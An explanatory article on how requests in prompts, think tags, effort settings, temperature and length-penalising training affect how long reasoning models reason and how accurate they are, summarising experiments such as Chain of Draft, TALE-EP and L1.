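# How Prompts, Think Tags and Sampling Control How Long Language Models Reason

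## What is a reasoning trace, and what can change its length?

A reasoning trace is the text a language model writes between reading a question and giving its final answer. In it, the model usually restates the problem, tries a calculation, checks the result, and sometimes switches to another approach. A trace can be one sentence or many pages long. The smaller of the two models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) averaged more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning per problem on problems from a hard American mathematics competition.

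A token is the unit of text, a word or part of one, that a model reads and writes. According to *Key Concepts*, the documentation for Alibaba's Qwen models, one token is about three or four characters of English, and the word "tokenization" splits into "token" and "ization". Companies that sell access to models generally charge by the token, and the user waits while the model writes each one, so trace length largely determines cost and delay. Longer traces often, though not always, produce more accurate answers, so making every trace as short as possible is a poor policy.

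### How a trace grows and stops

A model does not compose a trace as a whole. It repeats a short cycle:

1. The model takes in all the text so far: the instructions, the question and whatever it has already written.
2. It assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. (Qwen's vocabulary has 151,646 tokens.)
3. A sampling rule picks one token.
4. The software adds that token to the end of the text, and the cycle starts again.

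One of the possible tokens is a closing marker, which ends the trace. Nothing in the cycle sets the length in advance. A trace is 3,000 tokens long when sampling produces 3,000 other tokens before the closing marker.

If the closing marker had a constant 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing at each step, traces would average about 1,000 tokens. At 1 in 500, they would average about 500. In practice the probability varies widely. The marker is very unlikely in the middle of a sentence and much more likely just after the model has stated a result. The example still shows how a small change in probability, repeated over thousands of steps, can halve or double the length of a trace. Any method of controlling length must either change this probability or override the model's choice from outside.

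Sometimes a model never writes the closing marker. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this problem in two small Qwen reasoning models, each with about four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), that were tested for comparison with Mellum2. On a noticeable share of prompts, they kept reasoning until they reached the maximum amount of text they could hold, without ever giving an answer. Without a cutoff, their scores fell to nearly zero. The Mellum2 team imposed a limit of 32,000 tokens, which it admits was arbitrary. Larger Qwen models stopped much more reliably. The team suspects that the small models had too little reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good outputs), but it has no definite explanation.

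### Temperature

The third step of the cycle leaves room for chance, and temperature is the setting that determines how much. The model produces a score $z_i$ for each token $i$, and the software converts the scores into probabilities by

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. A small $T$ magnifies the gaps between scores, so the favourite wins more often. A large $T$ shrinks them. At zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software just takes the most probable token every time, a rule with the name greedy decoding.

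Suppose a model has just written "so the total is 60" and only three tokens have any real chance of coming next. The percentages below for a temperature of 1 are invented, and those for other temperatures are calculated from the formula.

| Next token | T = 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| closing marker | 100% | 78% | 60% | 47% |
| "Wait" | 0% | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| "So" | 0% | 2% | 10% | 19% |

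In this example, a higher temperature makes the trace more likely to continue. If "Wait" had been the most likely option, a higher temperature would have made the trace more likely to stop, so the example doesn't show whether raising the temperature makes traces longer or shorter overall. There is also no single standard temperature. For Qwen3.8-27B, an August 2026 model, Qwen recommends 1.0 when the model writes a trace and 0.7 when it answers directly.

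### From "think step by step" to effort settings

Researchers first got models to reason at length just by asking. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) started the model's answer with "Let's think step by step", let the model continue, and then extracted a result with a second prompt, such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". They used greedy decoding, which involves no random sampling. With an OpenAI model of the time, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, an arithmetic set. The sentence helped much less on problems that needed only one step. On AddSub, a set of simple sums, accuracy fell from 72.2% to 69.6%. The sentence also didn't help on common-sense questions.

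That model was a forerunner of today's chat-tuned models, which are trained to follow instructions in conversation but not specifically to write long traces. A chat-tuned model will reason at length if prompted to, but the reasoning is part of its reply, and no special marker separates it from the answer.

OpenAI's o1, introduced in September 2024, popularised reasoning models, which have learned, usually through reinforcement learning, to write a trace before answering even when the user doesn't ask for one. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison suggested thinking of o1 as a specialised extension of the step-by-step prompt. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 solved an average of 11.1 of the 15 problems on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 1.8 for the chat-tuned GPT-4o. Accuracy also kept rising as o1 used more computation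 on each answer. OpenAI showed users only a summary of the trace.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), published in January by the Chinese company DeepSeek, made public how a model could learn to write such traces. The researchers took a model without conversational training and gave it a short template with instructions to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. They then rewarded it for correct answers and for using the tags. They did not reward length, yet the traces grew steadily over training, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and AIME accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Late in training, they raised the maximum reply length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped, apparently because the old limit had been holding the model back.

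Users could not turn off the reasoning in the first reasoning models. The machine-learning writer Raschka, in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, notes that DeepSeek-R1 tends to use a lot of tokens even on simple prompts. Hybrid models addressed this with a switch that determines whether the model answers with or without a trace. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes an early example, which was trained on both kinds of reply. OpenAI's gpt-oss models followed in August 2025 with three effort settings (low, medium and high). An effort setting is a label or number that a model has learned to associate with an amount of reasoning. For the larger gpt-oss model, moving from low to high raised accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 50.4% to 92.5%.

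Effort settings are now standard, and there are more of them than before. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) describes the usual ones, from low ("the least thinking") through medium, high and xhigh to max ("the most thinking this model offers"). *GTAGym* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in video games, tested GPT-6 Astra at high, Kimi K3 at max and Qwen3.8-27B at xhigh. Some models take a number instead. Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, accepts any value between 0 and 1.

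The same effort label can mean different settings, even for a single model. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide to running that model with the open-source program vLLM, warns that "high" means 75 out of 100 on DeepSeek's own service but 50 in vLLM. According to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* documentation, requesting low effort from the larger V4 Pro model sets it to high. Anyone comparing results at "high" from two sources needs to check which setting the model received in each.

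### One exchange as the model sees it

Chat software puts the separate messages of a conversation into a fixed text format, called the chat template, and the model receives them as one continuous sequence of tokens. In Qwen's template, each message starts with a marker and the name of a role (system, user or assistant) and ends with another marker. The system message contains standing instructions, usually from the application's developer. Think tags enclose the reasoning trace. The opening tag is typically the word "think" in angle brackets, and the closing tag adds a slash before the word.

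The table shows an invented exchange from the first token to the last. It combines Qwen's layout with the effort line from gpt-oss, though gpt-oss uses differently named markers to separate the trace from the answer.

| Part of the sequence | Text in this example | Who writes it | Control that acts here |
|---|---|---|---|
| System message | "Reasoning: low" | the software, from the user's or developer's choice | effort setting |
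| User message | "Pens come in packs of 12. How many are in 5 packs? Think briefly." | the user | request in the prompt |
| Opening think tag | the tag alone | the chat template or the model | tags: an empty pair here makes a hybrid model skip the trace |
| First words of the trace | "Okay, 5 packs" | the model, unless someone supplies them | choice of first words |
| Rest of the trace | "of 12 pens make 60. Check: 12 × 5 = 60." | the model | sampling rule, at every token the model writes |
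| Closing think tag | the tag alone | the model, or software that steps in | end of the trace: a token limit, or a word such as "Wait" in place of the tag |
| Answer | "60 pens." | the model | limit on the whole reply |

The effort setting and the request both reach the model as a few words near the top of the text, but gpt-oss was trained with lines like "Reasoning: low", whereas "Think briefly" relies on the model's general ability to follow instructions. The user may never see the words that an effort setting adds. Choosing an effort level in Qwen3.8's template inserts a written instruction into the system message, according to *Enhanced Qwen 3.8 Chat Templates for vLLM*, a third-party modification of that template.

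The same template writes the opening tag, so the model's own output begins inside the trace. Text placed at the start of the model's reply in this way is called a prefill. A prefill works because, in the cycle described above, the model continues from whatever the sequence contains, no matter who put it there. Anyone who can write the opening tag can therefore also write the first words of the trace, or close the trace at once. The software can also close the trace later, by counting tokens and inserting the closing tag when the count reaches a limit.

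The sampling rule has no row in the table because it adds no text. It applies to every token the model writes, from the first to the end of the answer.

### How researchers measure length and accuracy

Length is usually measured by counting the tokens between the think tags. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) reports this count for each problem at each effort level of the two gpt-oss models, and calls it a coarse stand-in for the computation involved. OpenAI's chart for the same models counts the trace and the answer together, so the two sets of figures are related but not interchangeable. Comparisons between model families need more care, because each family splits text into tokens with its own vocabulary, and the same paragraph can produce different counts.

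Accuracy is the share of problems with a correct final answer. For mathematics, a program compares the answer with a reference, and for programming, it runs the code against tests. The quality of the trace does not affect the score, so a reply that hits the token limit before reaching an answer normally counts as wrong. According to vLLM's guide, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with a small limit can use all its tokens on the trace and return an empty answer, which makes the model look broken.

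At any temperature above zero, a model can give different answers to the same question. One year's AIME has only 30 questions, so a single lucky answer moves the score by more than three points. The Qwen3 team therefore sampled each AIME question 64 times and averaged the results. That average, often written pass@1, estimates how often one attempt succeeds. Consensus scoring instead counts only the model's most common answer across many attempts. On the 2024 AIME, o1 scored 74% on single attempts and 83% by consensus among 64. The consensus run used roughly 64 times as many tokens, so its score is little evidence of what a longer trace would have achieved.

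Five tests appear often in research on reasoning length. The scores below are for Qwen3-235B-A22B, the largest Qwen3 model, with its reasoning trace turned off and on.

| Test | What it contains | Without trace | With trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | school mathematics in short word problems | not in this comparison | not in this comparison |
| MATH-500 | 500 competition mathematics problems | 91.2% | 98.0% |
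| AIME (2025) | harder competition mathematics, for the strongest high-school students | 24.7% | 81.5% |
| GPQA (Diamond subset) | graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics | 62.9% | 71.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (version 5) | programming problems | 35.3% | 70.7% |

The comparison is imperfect because the Qwen3 team used slightly different sampling settings for the two modes and, on LiveCodeBench, loosened the prompt when the trace was on. Neither change seems likely to explain the 57-point gap on AIME. The gap on GPQA is only 8 points, perhaps because those questions depend more on factual knowledge, which extra reasoning can't supply.

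The choice of test also limits what an experiment on length can detect. OpenAI said in 2024 that the best models did too well on GSM8K and MATH, the larger collection from which MATH-500 was drawn, for those tests to tell them apart. By August 2026, Qwen3.8-27B, with about a ninth as many parameters as the model in the table, had reached 89.2% on GPQA Diamond and 90.3% on a later version of LiveCodeBench. When a model already gets nearly everything right, a longer trace can barely improve its score, so the experiment can mostly show how far the trace can shrink before accuracy drops.

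## Do models obey a request to think briefly, longer or for a set number of tokens?

Asking is the easiest way to control the length of a reasoning trace, because it requires only a prompt. Chat-tuned models write much less when asked to be brief, though this often makes them somewhat less accurate. Reasoning models also usually write less when asked, but they rarely hit a stated number of tokens, and the same request can halve one model's trace and barely affect another's.

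### Requests to chat-tuned models

A chat-tuned model reasons in its reply, so a request about its reasoning is an ordinary instruction about text the user will read. In 2022, Kojima and colleagues tested the prompt "Let's think step by step", which requests reasoning without specifying a length. Most later experiments tested requests for less reasoning.

In *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, Lee, Che and Peng (2025) compared 31 requests on chat-tuned models from 2024. The table shows six of these requests for two models, on 500 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. The token counts cover the whole reply.

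| Request | GPT-4o: tokens | GPT-4o: accuracy | Llama 3.3 70B: tokens | Llama 3.3 70B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Only give the final answer." | 10 | 42% | 20 | 43% |
| "Think step-by-step." | 586 | 81% | 552 | 74% |
| "Be concise." | 415 | 80% | 443 | 77% |
| "Respond in Chinese" | 326 | 75% | 363 | 74% |
| "Only use numbers or equations." | 222 | 79% | 304 | 63% |
| "Do not use proper grammar." | 189 | 79% | 217 | 68% |

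Lee and colleagues found that "Be concise" shortened GPT-4o's replies by 29% and Llama's by 20% compared with "Think step-by-step", while accuracy barely changed. Telling the models to ignore grammar shortened replies far more, but accuracy fell by 2 points for GPT-4o and 6 for Llama. They also tried numerical limits on words, letters, tokens and steps. The models did not always stay within these limits, but the limits still produced a wide range of reply lengths.

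When Lee and colleagues plotted accuracy against length, nearly all 31 requests fell close to one curve. Whether a model reasoned in bullet points, equations or Chinese mattered much less than how many tokens it used. They explain the curve by supposing that each question has a minimum length, which they call its token complexity. If question $i$ has the minimum $\tau_i$ and the model's reply contains $t_i$ tokens, the model answers correctly if and only if

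$$t_i \ge \tau_i$$

On one MATH-500 question, the minimum for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about 53 tokens, and 29 of the 31 replies fitted the rule. Across all the models and tests, the rule correctly predicted success or failure for between 90% and 97% of replies. That range somewhat overstates the rule's accuracy, because Lee and colleagues chose each minimum to fit the same 31 replies they tested it on, and a question that a model always gets right fits automatically. Still, the rule would explain why accuracy barely falls at first as replies get shorter and then drops sharply, since cutting a reply does no harm until it falls below the minimum for its question.

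Limiting the length of each step, rather than the whole reply, lets the model take as many steps as the question needs. In *Chain of Draft*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) asked models to think step by step but use at most five words per step. They also included worked examples in the same terse style in the prompt ("20 - x = 12; x = 20 - 12 = 8"). On GSM8K, GPT-4o's replies shrank from 205 tokens to 44 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 190 to 40. Each model lost a little over 4 points of accuracy, ending at about 91%.

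Without the examples, the request still cut replies by at least 70%, but GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.8% to 84.4%. Claude's fell from 90.4% to 65.5%, barely above the 61.9% it scored when it answered directly. Small models, with roughly three billion parameters or fewer, lost 8 to 27 percentage points.

### When a budget is too small

A user can also name a total number of tokens. Han, Wang and colleagues showed in *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning* (December 2024) that a lower limit can produce a longer reply. They gave the chat-tuned GPT-4o-mini a word problem that involves adding up the hours of five after-work activities. The reply took 258 tokens with the prompt "Let's think step by step", 86 when they asked for fewer than 50, and 157 when they asked for fewer than 10. All three replies reached the correct answer, 17 hours.

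The adherence error measures how far a reply misses its budget:

$$\text{adherence error} = \frac{\text{tokens used} - \text{tokens requested}}{\text{tokens requested}}$$

An error of zero means the model used exactly the requested number. In this example, the error is (86 − 50) / 50 = +0.72 for the budget of 50, and (157 − 10) / 10 = +14.7 for the budget of 10.

Han and colleagues saw the same rebound with GPT-4o-mini and Yi-Lightning on a sample of college mathematics problems, and named it token elasticity. They propose that a model ignores a limit it cannot meet and goes back to its usual, longer style. This is plausible but remains a conjecture, because they measured only lengths and answers.

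TALE-EP is a two-step method designed to avoid impossible budgets. The model first estimates the fewest tokens the question requires, then receives a second prompt with an instruction to stay below that number. On average, this cut token use by 67% and lowered accuracy by less than 3%. Like the step-by-step experiments of 2022, these results are dated. They come from chat-tuned models that companies have since replaced, and TALE-EP behaved very differently when researchers later tried it on reasoning models.

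### Token budgets for reasoning models

Reasoning models often fail to follow requests about the length of their reasoning trace, the text they produce before the reply. In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave six open reasoning models 300 questions, each with one instruction about how to reason, such as to stay within a word limit, use a certain language or avoid commas. They tested each instruction both on the trace and on reasoning written in the reply. The models followed 57.3% of the instructions in their replies but only 15.6% in their traces.

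Those averages cover six kinds of instruction, including two that no model followed in its trace (writing in capitals and using the JSON data format), so 15.6% is not a success rate for length instructions alone. In one example, the researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 to add 10 and 5 with fewer than five words of reasoning, and it exceeded the limit just by restating the request at the start of its trace.

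Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, prompted two Qwen3 models to keep their reasoning under 256, 512 or 1,024 tokens on GSM8K problems. Qwen3-8B uses all eight billion of its parameters for every token, while Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about three billion of its 30 billion. Verma ran each test with five random seeds, which give the sampling different starting points, and averaged the results.

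| Tokens requested | Qwen3-8B: tokens used | Qwen3-8B: adherence error | Qwen3-8B: accuracy | Qwen3-30B-A3B: tokens used | Qwen3-30B-A3B: adherence error | Qwen3-30B-A3B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 433 | +0.69 | 92.0% | 397 | +0.55 | 97.3% |
| 512 | 667 | +0.30 | 90.0% | 479 | −0.06 | 94.0% |
| 1,024 | 735 | −0.28 | 89.3% | 565 | −0.45 | 96.7% |

For Qwen3-8B, the three errors are (433 − 256) / 256 = +0.69, (667 − 512) / 512 = +0.30 and (735 − 1,024) / 1,024 = −0.28. The largest request was four times the smallest, but the trace was only 1.7 times as long, and for Qwen3-30B-A3B only 1.4 times. The rebound that Han and colleagues described did not appear, though a budget of 256 tokens is far less extreme than a budget of 10.

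The request set a maximum, so a model that finishes early, producing a negative error, has obeyed it. Only positive errors are failures to obey, and the averages hide some of them. With a 256-token budget, Qwen3-8B went over on 82.5% of problems. With a 1,024-token budget, it went over on 15.7%, although its average was well below the limit.

Accuracy hardly changed, and Verma attributes the small differences to chance variation between seeds. Verma concludes that both models drifted towards a length determined by the problem, so that requesting more tokens did not raise accuracy and requesting fewer did not reduce token use. The claim about token use is too strong. Lowering the request from 1,024 to 256 tokens shortened Qwen3-8B's traces by 41% with no measurable loss of accuracy, although the request did not guarantee any particular length.

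The problem alone probably didn't determine the length, either. Verma's chapter has no run without a budget, but *DART* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reports an average trace of 1,888 tokens for the same model on the same test with no request for brevity. The prompts and sampling settings may have differed from Verma's, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But the gap is large enough to suggest that all three of Verma's requests, including the loosest, shortened the traces considerably.

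GSM8K is easy for these models, and a budget might matter more on problems that tend to produce long traces. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, asked seven open models to use no more than 8,000 reasoning tokens on programming tasks, including competition problems. The share of traces longer than 8,000 tokens fell substantially only for OLMo3-7B, from 36% to 22%. It changed much less for most of the others and rose for OpenReason-7B.

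### Percentages and plain requests for brevity

Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to cut its reasoning by a percentage instead of giving it a token count. On MATH-500, they told it to "reduce 90% of the tokens in your Chain-of-Thought process", then repeated the test with smaller percentages. Without a request, the model averaged 4,602 tokens per trace and 94.6% accuracy.

| Requested cut | Actual cut | Accuracy |
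|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.7% | 94.0% |
| 30% | 30.4% | 94.4% |
| 50% | 37.2% | 95.8% |
| 70% | 34.6% | 94.6% |
| 90% | 42.7% | 95.2% |

When asked to cut its reasoning by 10%, the model cut nearly three times that much, but when asked for 90%, it cut less than half of what was requested. A 90% cut would have left 460 tokens, and the model used 2,637, an adherence error of +4.7. The model seems to have responded to every version as roughly the same instruction to be brief, with a small adjustment for the number. It also had no unshortened trace to compare with, so it could not have calculated the target exactly.

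If the number matters so little, a plain request to be concise may work about as well. *SEER* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added one sentence to programming prompts: "Please provide your reasoning as concisely as possible, avoiding redundant or unnecessary steps." The table shows the effect on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. The R1-Distill models are smaller models that DeepSeek trained on output from DeepSeek-R1.

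| Model | Tokens without request | Tokens with request | Change in length | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3,839 | 3,464 | −9.8% | +0.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 3,640 | 3,063 | −15.9% | +2.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 3,282 | 2,890 | −11.9% | +1.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 3,136 | 2,610 | −16.8% | +1.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 2,363 | 2,236 | −5.4% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3,604 | 2,490 | −30.9% | +3.1 |
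| gpt-oss-20b | 481 | 238 | −50.5% | +4.9 |

On MBPP, a second set of Python problems, the cuts ranged from 0.2% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B to 48.7% for gpt-oss-20b. Accuracy changed by between −5.6 and +3.7 points, so the gains on HumanEval don't hold generally. Some of the HumanEval gains may come from replies that would otherwise have hit the limit of 16,384 tokens. Without the request, Qwen3-8B hit that limit on 11 of the 164 HumanEval problems, and its gain of 3.1 points is only five problems.

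gpt-oss-20b's response stands out, especially since its traces were already the shortest. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model is more sensitive to such requests because it has built-in control of reasoning length. Its training on effort settings may carry over to requests in ordinary language. But the models differ in many other ways, and Qwen3-8B, which has no such settings, also responded much more than the R1-Distill models. Testing the idea would require comparing two versions of one model, one trained with effort settings and one without.

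Requests for brevity also have less effect on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the Chain of Draft prompt, which asks for at most five words per step. Traces shrank by 74% on GSM8K, by 37% on MATH-500 and by only 5% on the 2025 AIME, where they still averaged 14,399 tokens. The other three models in the experiment also shortened their traces least on AIME, the benchmark with the longest traces.

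TALE-EP produced the most erratic results. With Qwen3-4B-Thinking on GSM8K, it more than tripled the average trace length, from 1,253 tokens to 4,295. With Qwen3-14B, it cut traces by over 90%. On MATH-500, they fell from 4,076 tokens to 368, and accuracy dropped from 94.8% to 79.2%. On AIME, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 16.7%. Because TALE-EP lets each model estimate its own budget, a poor estimate could explain part of the loss in accuracy.

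Vague requests for brevity can also lower accuracy. In the programming experiment by Twist and colleagues, Qwen3-32B rarely ran out of tokens even without such a request, yet it lost 17 to 19 points of accuracy under two prompts that encouraged brevity without naming a number. One asked it to keep its reasoning brief. The other told it not to reason step by step and to consider briefly the inputs, outputs, edge cases and design. The model largely kept its accuracy when asked to use at most 8,000 tokens, perhaps because most of its traces were already within that limit.

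The same kind of prompt can help a model that tends to get stuck. With the prompt about inputs and edge cases, the share of Qwen3-8B's traces that filled the 32,000-token limit fell from 21.4% to 3.6%, while accuracy stayed similar. Most traces that hit the limit were repeating text in a loop, so the prompt probably worked by keeping the model out of loops. But CodeReason-7B still filled the limit on more than 45% of tasks, even with the prompt that worked best for it.

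### Why a request shifts the length without setting it

A request stays in the sequence while the model writes, so it can affect the probability of every later token, including the closing marker. Suppose again that the closing marker has a constant chance of appearing at each step. Shortening the average trace from 735 to 433 tokens would then require raising that chance from 0.14% to 0.23%. A request can produce a shift of that kind, but the software does not read the number in the user's sentence, so nothing forces the trace to end at token 256 unless the software enforces a separate limit.

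This much follows from how models generate text. Neither that nor the experiments on prompts can explain why the shift is usually so much smaller than requested.

The problem itself may require a certain amount of reasoning. This fits the small cuts on AIME and resembles the minimum lengths that Lee and colleagues estimated for chat-tuned models, but it doesn't explain the GSM8K results well. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on condensed traces, its average trace on GSM8K fell from 1,325 tokens to 102, while accuracy fell only from 96.6% to 94.7%. Even with the answer included, the shortened output averaged under 300 tokens. Qwen3-14B is larger than Qwen3-8B, but the result suggests that a trace of 433 tokens on these problems reflects a learned tendency more than what the problems require.

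Models probably follow instructions poorly in their traces because of how they are trained. Kwon and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, with little regard for what the trace looks like. This training gives a model little incentive to apply the user's instructions to its trace. That would explain why the same models followed instructions far better in their replies, though Kwon and colleagues offer it only as a possible cause. Models may also be bad at tracking how many tokens they have written, but none of these experiments measured that.

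If habit is the obstacle, more direct methods should work better than a request, and some do. *DoubtLess* (2026) describes a technique that adjusts a large model's token scores at each step, using the difference between a brief and a wordy version of a small model. On two model families, it removed about three times as many tokens as a prompt asking for brevity did. Developers can also train a model to obey a stated length.

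### Longer traces and larger models

The numerical requests in these experiments were all upper limits, so they do not show whether a reasoning model would write 5,000 tokens if the user asked for at least that many. Raising an upper limit is unlikely to have that effect, because the model may already be stopping far short of it. *ReasonLab* (2026) tested a related control, a thinking budget that the user selects as a setting, on multiple-choice questions. At the medium setting, models averaged between 590 and 1,611 reasoning tokens per question, only 7% to 20% of the budget.

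The evidence on length also comes mainly from open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. Verma's finding that accuracy stays flat is especially narrow, because GSM8K requires little reasoning and leaves these models little room to improve. Short traces may still reduce accuracy on harder tasks, as they did for Qwen3-32B on programming.

Twist and colleagues warn that larger or closed models may behave differently. Closed models are harder to study because their developers often hide the reasoning traces, which is why Kwon and colleagues excluded Claude and OpenAI's o-series in October 2025. But length can be tested without the text of the traces. *ReasonLab* used only token counts and final answers, and the same approach would work for requests in a prompt.

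Size alone does not seem to make a model follow instructions in its reasoning trace. Kwon and colleagues tested models including DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion, and the best score for following such instructions was 25%. Training may matter more. Frontier models with effort settings may respond to a plain request more like gpt-oss-20b than like the older Qwen and DeepSeek models, but one 20-billion-parameter model tested on two sets of short Python problems is weak evidence for that.

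## Why do trained effort settings work better than ordinary requests?

Most effort settings reach the model as text, such as "Reasoning: low" for gpt-oss or "Thinking effort level: 0.8" for Inkling. When a user selects medium effort on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, the chat template adds "{reasoning effort: efficient}" to their latest message, as Raschka explains. These lines work better than ordinary requests because the developers trained the model to write more or less depending on which line the prompt contains. The lines themselves don't count tokens or stop the model.

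### How L1 learned to follow a token count

The big companies publish few details of this training, so a small research model is the best place to see how it works. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters to follow a token count in the prompt. The model could already solve mathematics problems at length. The training repeated four steps:

1. Take a problem from a set of 40,000 with known answers and add "Think for N tokens", where N is a random number between 100 and 4,000. (The project page gives the wording as "Think for exactly N tokens".)
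2. Let the model write several replies.
3. Give each reply a reward based on its correctness and its distance from N.
4. Adjust the model's parameters so that replies with above-average rewards become more likely.

The reward is

$$r = c - \alpha\,|N - n|$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $n$ is the number of tokens the model wrote, and $\alpha$ is 0.0003. Suppose the prompt asks for 1,000 tokens and the model reaches the correct answer in 1,500. The reward is 1 − 0.0003 × 500 = 0.85. Other replies to the same prompt would earn these rewards:

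| Answer | Tokens written | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| correct | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| correct | 1,500 | 0.85 |
| correct | 3,000 | 0.40 |
| wrong | 1,000 | 0.00 |
| wrong | 1,500 | −0.15 |

A correct answer scores lower than a wrong answer of exactly the right length only if it misses the target by more than 3,333 tokens, so this value of $\alpha$ gives correctness much more weight than length.

The model learns to use the number in the prompt because N is chosen at random. A correct reply of 1,500 tokens scores 1.00 if N is 1,500 but only 0.37 if N is 3,600, so the model can't do well across the whole range by always writing the same length. DeepSeek-R1's original training did not reward length, so it gave the model no such reason to use a number in the prompt.

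Aggarwal and Welleck tested L1 with requests for 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens. On mathematics, the average length was within about 3% of the request. That figure somewhat understates the typical error, because replies that are too long and too short cancel out. The root-mean-square error, which avoids this cancelling, was 18%, or roughly 180 tokens on a request for 1,000. Another 500 training steps reduced it to 10% but slightly lowered accuracy on the longest replies.

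Control was weaker outside mathematics, the only subject in the training set. The mean error was 21% on tests of general reasoning and 41% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. On MMLU, the errors were largest when the prompt requested the longest reasoning, probably because the questions don't need 3,600 tokens of it.

L1 got one math problem wrong when asked for 512 tokens and right when asked for 3,600. The problem was to find the largest real part of an expression containing a complex number. In the shorter reply, L1 added 104,976 and 186,624 and got 391,600 instead of 291,600. In the longer reply, it got the sum right. A single example could be luck, but words that signal checking and self-correction were also about twice as frequent in L1's 4,096-token outputs as in its 512-token outputs, even after adjusting for length.

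An exact target wastes tokens on easy problems, because the model has to keep writing after it has the answer. Aggarwal and Welleck therefore trained the model for 120 more steps to treat N as a maximum, and named the result L1-Max. A wrong answer now earns 0, and a correct one earns

$$r = \alpha\,(N - n) + 0.5$$

with the result kept between 0 and 1. If N is 1,000, a correct answer earns 0.35 at 1,500 tokens, 0.50 at 1,000 and 0.65 at 500. Staying within the limit is better than exceeding it, and finishing early is better still. L1-Max matched the accuracy of a comparable model without length training, and sometimes used only half as many tokens as the exact version.

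L1 is a small model, and its training never involved replies longer than about 4,000 tokens. According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), the Korean company Naver trained this reasoning model with both of L1's rewards, using budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. It trained the model first on exact lengths for about 300 steps, then on maximum lengths for about 100.

### From token counts to effort labels

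To choose a good token count, a user has to know roughly how much reasoning a problem requires, which often isn't clear until someone has solved it. A label such as "low" doesn't require that estimate. Raschka describes two main ways to train a model to follow such labels. Developers can fine-tune the model on example replies that pair each label with traces of the desired length, or they can use reinforcement learning and penalise length more heavily when the prompt contains a low-effort label. Many developers combine the two.

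| Model | Settings | What made the lengths differ in training |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | low, medium, high | not published |
| Inkling | a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1 | a higher cost per token at lower effort |
| DeepSeek V4 | Non-think, Think High, Think Max | a different length penalty and context window for each mode |
| Kimi K3 | low, high, max | a token budget for each problem, smaller at lower effort |
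| Nemotron 3 Ultra | off, medium, regular | example traces from gpt-oss-120b, then rewards adjusted for length |

Inkling's method is the easiest to follow. Thinking Machines has not published the exact reward, but Raschka thinks it probably resembles

$$r = c - \lambda(e)\,n$$

where $e$ is the effort value and $\lambda(e)$ is the cost of one token at that effort. Unlike L1's reward, this one contains no target length. It puts a price on tokens, and the best length depends on what the tokens can buy.

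As an invented example, suppose that 2,000 more tokens of checking would raise the chance of a correct answer from 80% to 90%, an expected gain of 0.10. If the penalty at low effort is 0.0001 per token, the checking adds a penalty of 0.20, and the model does better to stop. If the penalty at high effort is 0.00001 per token, the checking adds only 0.02, and the model does better to continue. On an easy problem, where the model is already 99% likely to be right, the checking can gain at most 0.01, which is less than the penalty at either setting. A model with this training should therefore write short traces on easy problems even at high effort.

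gpt-oss behaves in a similar way, whatever its training was. OpenAI discloses only that a higher level increases the average length of the trace. On hard competition mathematics, traces at high effort can run to tens of thousands of tokens. In *BiasTrace* (2026), a study of social bias in model outputs, gpt-oss-120b averaged just 86 tokens at medium effort and 24 at low. The median at low effort was zero, so at least half of those replies had no trace at all. A label shifts the length for a given problem, but it doesn't tell the user how many tokens to expect.

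According to *Thinking effort*, Thinking Machines' documentation for Inkling, higher effort values generally produce more reasoning, but this isn't guaranteed for any one reply. A value of 0.0 discourages reasoning but does not prevent it. The named presets are unevenly spaced: low is 0.3, medium 0.6, high 0.9 and xhigh 0.99.

Kimi K3's reward penalizes long replies much more harshly than L1's. Its developer, Moonshot, estimates a token budget for each training problem. In Raschka's account of the technical report, a correct answer to a simple, checkable problem scores +1 and a wrong answer scores 0, but any reply over the budget scores −1. A correct answer that is one token over the budget therefore scores lower than a wrong answer within it. Under L1's reward, the same correct answer would lose only 0.0003.

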